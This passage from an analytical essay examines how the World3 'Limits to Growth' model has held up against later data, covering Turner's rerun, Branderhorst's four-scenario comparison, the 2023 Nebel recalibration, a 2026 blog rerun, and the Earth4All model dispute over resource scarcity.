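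Turner repeated the experiment and found something similar. Industrial output per person stayed level for decades and then fell, so the changes had delayed the collapse but not prevented it. He argued that the critics had unknowingly recreated part of the stabilised-world run, in which people limit their material consumption. In its own tests in 1974, the World3 team had found that overshoot and collapse persisted even after large changes to many parameters.

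Turner's rerun is a good answer to the claim that the collapse disappears. His other argument, that an over-sensitive model could not have matched forty years of data, is much weaker. The match shows that one set of parameters fits, but not that the model would turn down at the same time, or for the same reason, with other sets that fit. A delay of several decades also matters to anyone who wants to know whether output will fall in the 2020s.

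### Ten variables and four scenarios

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised, compared the 2004 version of World3 with data available in 2019. Branderhorst published the work the next year under the name Herrington. Her ten variables include two that the World3 team added in 2004, human welfare and the ecological footprint. She used several proxies where a single one seemed doubtful, such as carbon dioxide and plastic for pollution.

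She compared four scenarios. "Business as usual" ends in collapse when resources run short. BAU2 has twice the resources and ends in collapse from pollution. The other two are new versions of "comprehensive technology", which ends in a moderate decline, and "stabilised world", which avoids a decline.

Branderhorst counted how often each scenario was closest to the data, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology was closest seven times, BAU2 six, business as usual four and stabilised world three. She had expected business as usual to fit best. She could not tell which of the top two fit better, as they barely differ before 2020. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, adds that the differences between scenarios were rarely big. The data therefore did not show whether to expect a collapse or a gentle decline, or whether resources or pollution would be the cause.

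Most levels were within 20 per cent of the data, which Branderhorst took as evidence of World3's accuracy. Her figures for the latest rate of change are less favourable. Each is the percentage by which the scenario's rate differs from the real one, so a value below −100 means the two were moving in opposite directions.

| Variable | Business as usual | BAU2 | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
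|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food per person | −230 | −213 | −162 | −173 |
| Death rate | −109 | −105 | −104 | −107 |
| Industrial output per person (investment) | −123 | −64 | −62 | −127 |
| Human welfare | −125 | −66 | −42 | −70 |

Food per person was already falling in all four scenarios but still rising in the data. Death rates had started to climb in the scenarios but not in the data. In the business as usual scenario, industrial output and welfare were also falling, while in the data investment and the UN's Human Development Index were rising.

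These are the first data that bear on the downturn, and they are evidence against the dates in these runs, especially in business as usual. They don't rule out a later downturn, and Branderhorst warns that rates of change are sensitive and that a few more years could alter her ranking. But a level within 20 per cent of the data is weak support for a scenario that has begun to move in the wrong direction.

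The pollution results also depended on the proxy. Business as usual had 59 per cent more pollution than the carbon dioxide data and 20 per cent less than the plastic data. Choosing one proxy after seeing the results could make the scenario appear to have too much or too little pollution.

### The 2023 recalibration

A modeller can also refit World3 to newer data instead of comparing its old runs with that data. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) did so for the growth of the economy and population, but noted that the assumptions about resources and persistent pollution were hard to check against available data. Those quantities cause the collapse in the standard run and in BAU2.

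Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a program to adjust 35 parameters. The program changed one parameter at a time, kept the value with the smallest error, and repeated this. At first it tried values between 50 and 150 per cent of each parameter's starting value. The error was a weighted average across eight series covering up to fifty years. It fell 18 per cent, from 0.332 in the business-as-usual scenario to 0.272.

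The improvement was uneven. The errors for industrial output and pollution fell by 40 and 50 per cent, but those for food and resources rose slightly, and the error for human welfare doubled. Some of the new values are also hard to believe:

- The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible.
- Pollution takes 116 years to have its effect, instead of 20.
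- Industrial capital lasts 15 years instead of 2. Factories rarely wear out in two years, so the old value may be a misprint.

The new pollution delay moves the peak of pollution about 50 years later, so in this version the collapse again comes from scarce resources. The initial stock of resources is 30 per cent larger than in business as usual. But when Nebel and colleagues started the search from twice the usual stock, it ended at an intermediate figure, with a slightly lower error than when they started from the usual stock. The past data therefore do not determine the size of the stock, although the date of the collapse depends on it.

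Nebel and colleagues list 21 changed parameters, 17 of which moved by more than 10 per cent, the size of change that the critics used in the 1970s. The model still overshot and collapsed in all their tests. This supports the World3 team's view that the pattern is robust, provided that the equations are right. The program adjusted only the numbers in those equations, so it could not have shown that a link was missing or had the wrong sign.

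By their measure, business as usual fitted slightly better than BAU2, with an error of 0.332 against 0.347, which reverses Branderhorst's ranking. A different measure of error, different weights and a few more years of data were enough to change which scenario fitted best.

Nebel and colleagues say that the recalibration is valid only for the rising part of the curves, because a collapse would rearrange the social and economic relations in the model. Yet they place a collapse between 2024 and 2030, and they point to recent falls in human development and a rise in the death rate in 2020 as signs of a turn. The pandemic explains those changes at least as well, and they say that World3 cannot reproduce such events.

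The program had already used the data up to about 2020, so only later years can test the recalibrated run.

### Since the recalibration

Berndt Warm reran the recalibrated model for a blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), and notes that it predicted a slump in industrial output by 2025 that did not happen. He attributes the error to distorted economic data from the pandemic. He raised the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, a value he chose because it made the model's industrial output match the world's production of motor vehicles. With this change, industrial output in the model peaks at about the present.

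This is a weak test because cars are a narrow proxy for industry and Warm changed only one parameter. He concedes that vehicle production could fit any of the three resource figures he tried, depending on what happens from 2026 to 2028.

A larger stock only postpones the peak. If resource use grows at a steady rate g, the total used so far grows at about the same rate, so making the stock m times larger delays the point at which half of it is gone by ln(m)/g years. With growth of 4 per cent, doubling the stock gives a delay of 0.69/0.04, or 17 years. Warm reads the peak of industrial output in the World3 team's 1974 report as about 2018 with the original stock and 2035 with twice as much, which is also 17 years apart. His own increase in the stock gives a delay of about four years.

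In World3, even large discoveries delay the collapse only briefly, so its defenders can reasonably call the collapse robust. But this also lets a modeller explain every missed date by assuming a slightly larger resource stock. The forecast is testable only if the modeller fixes the stock in advance, from geological evidence, and accepts the resulting date.

### Earth4All and its critics

Earth4All is a newer world model that accompanies *Earth for All*, a 2022 book for the Club of Rome, and runs from 1980 to 2100. Its main architect was Jørgen Randers, a member of the World3 team. One of its two scenarios continues present policies, and the other adds large programmes against poverty, inequality and climate change.

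In January 2024 Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and two colleagues sent the Club a review, *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)*, that called for it to take the Earth4All model down. They objected that the model does not track mass or energy, so materials can appear from nowhere. They also found that most of its results came from forcing functions, which make a variable follow a path the modeller has chosen. In the model, employment exceeds the working-age population after 2040, and nobody dies before the age of 60.

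One test of Earth4All seemed to reveal a wrong sign, because lengthening the period in which women have children made the population smaller. The model calculates yearly births as the number of women aged 20 to 40, times children per woman, divided by the length of the fertile period. With 1,000 women, two children each and a 20-year period, that gives 100 births a year. Changing only the period to 25 years gives 80. But women would then be having children from 20 to 45, so there would be about 1,250 of them and still 100 births a year.

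The modelling team replied in Earth4All (2024) that the period has to stay at 20 years unless the age group also changes, so the model is correct as it stands. A sign can therefore appear wrong because someone changed one number that another part of the model depends on.

The team preferred the word "guidelines" to "forcing functions" for the curves that relate births, energy use, food demand and other behaviour to income per person. The curves are based mostly on data from 1980 to 2020. The team conceded that the model does not generate all its behaviour internally, and that the extra 0.3 per cent of yearly productivity growth in the baseline scenario was an unfortunate choice.

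The curves, though called guidelines, are not necessarily causal, because income rose together with schooling and health care. They are reasonable for extrapolating similar development but less reliable in the scenario with new programmes, where governments would raise incomes in unusual ways.

Randers (2024), in *Jorgen Randers response to A scientific review of the Earth4All "model"*, defended the simplifications by saying that the model was not meant to forecast in detail and that the book was essentially complete before the team generated the scenarios. His answer on deaths before 60 was stronger, because a regional version with 20 age groups and realistic death rates gave a similar forecast of world population. He also considered it meaningless to run the model beyond 2100, as the reviewers had done when they found a negative number of people aged 20 to 40.

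His appeal to the model's purpose resembles one made in defence of FRIDA, a recent global model. *Response to Referee #1 Report* admits that the FRIDA team overstated how well the model reproduced past business cycles, and says that the team never designed it to do so. A reader can assess that admission more easily than a general statement that models are not for prediction.

The most important disagreement is about resources. Randers left out energy and material balances because, after decades of thought, he believes scarcity will not determine emissions or inequality before 2100. He argues that raw materials cost only a small share of world output, and that producers will find more or use substitutes. The reviewers believe metal shortages will severely limit renewable energy. Randers told them to build their own model and show that it overturned the book's message.

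That suggestion doesn't settle the matter, because each side would build its own answer into its model. Earth4All has no stock of resources, so its runs cannot end in depletion and are not evidence that depletion won't happen. World3's standard run collapses because scarce resources reduce industrial capital. Randers helped build that link in 1972 and left it out of Earth4All fifty years later.
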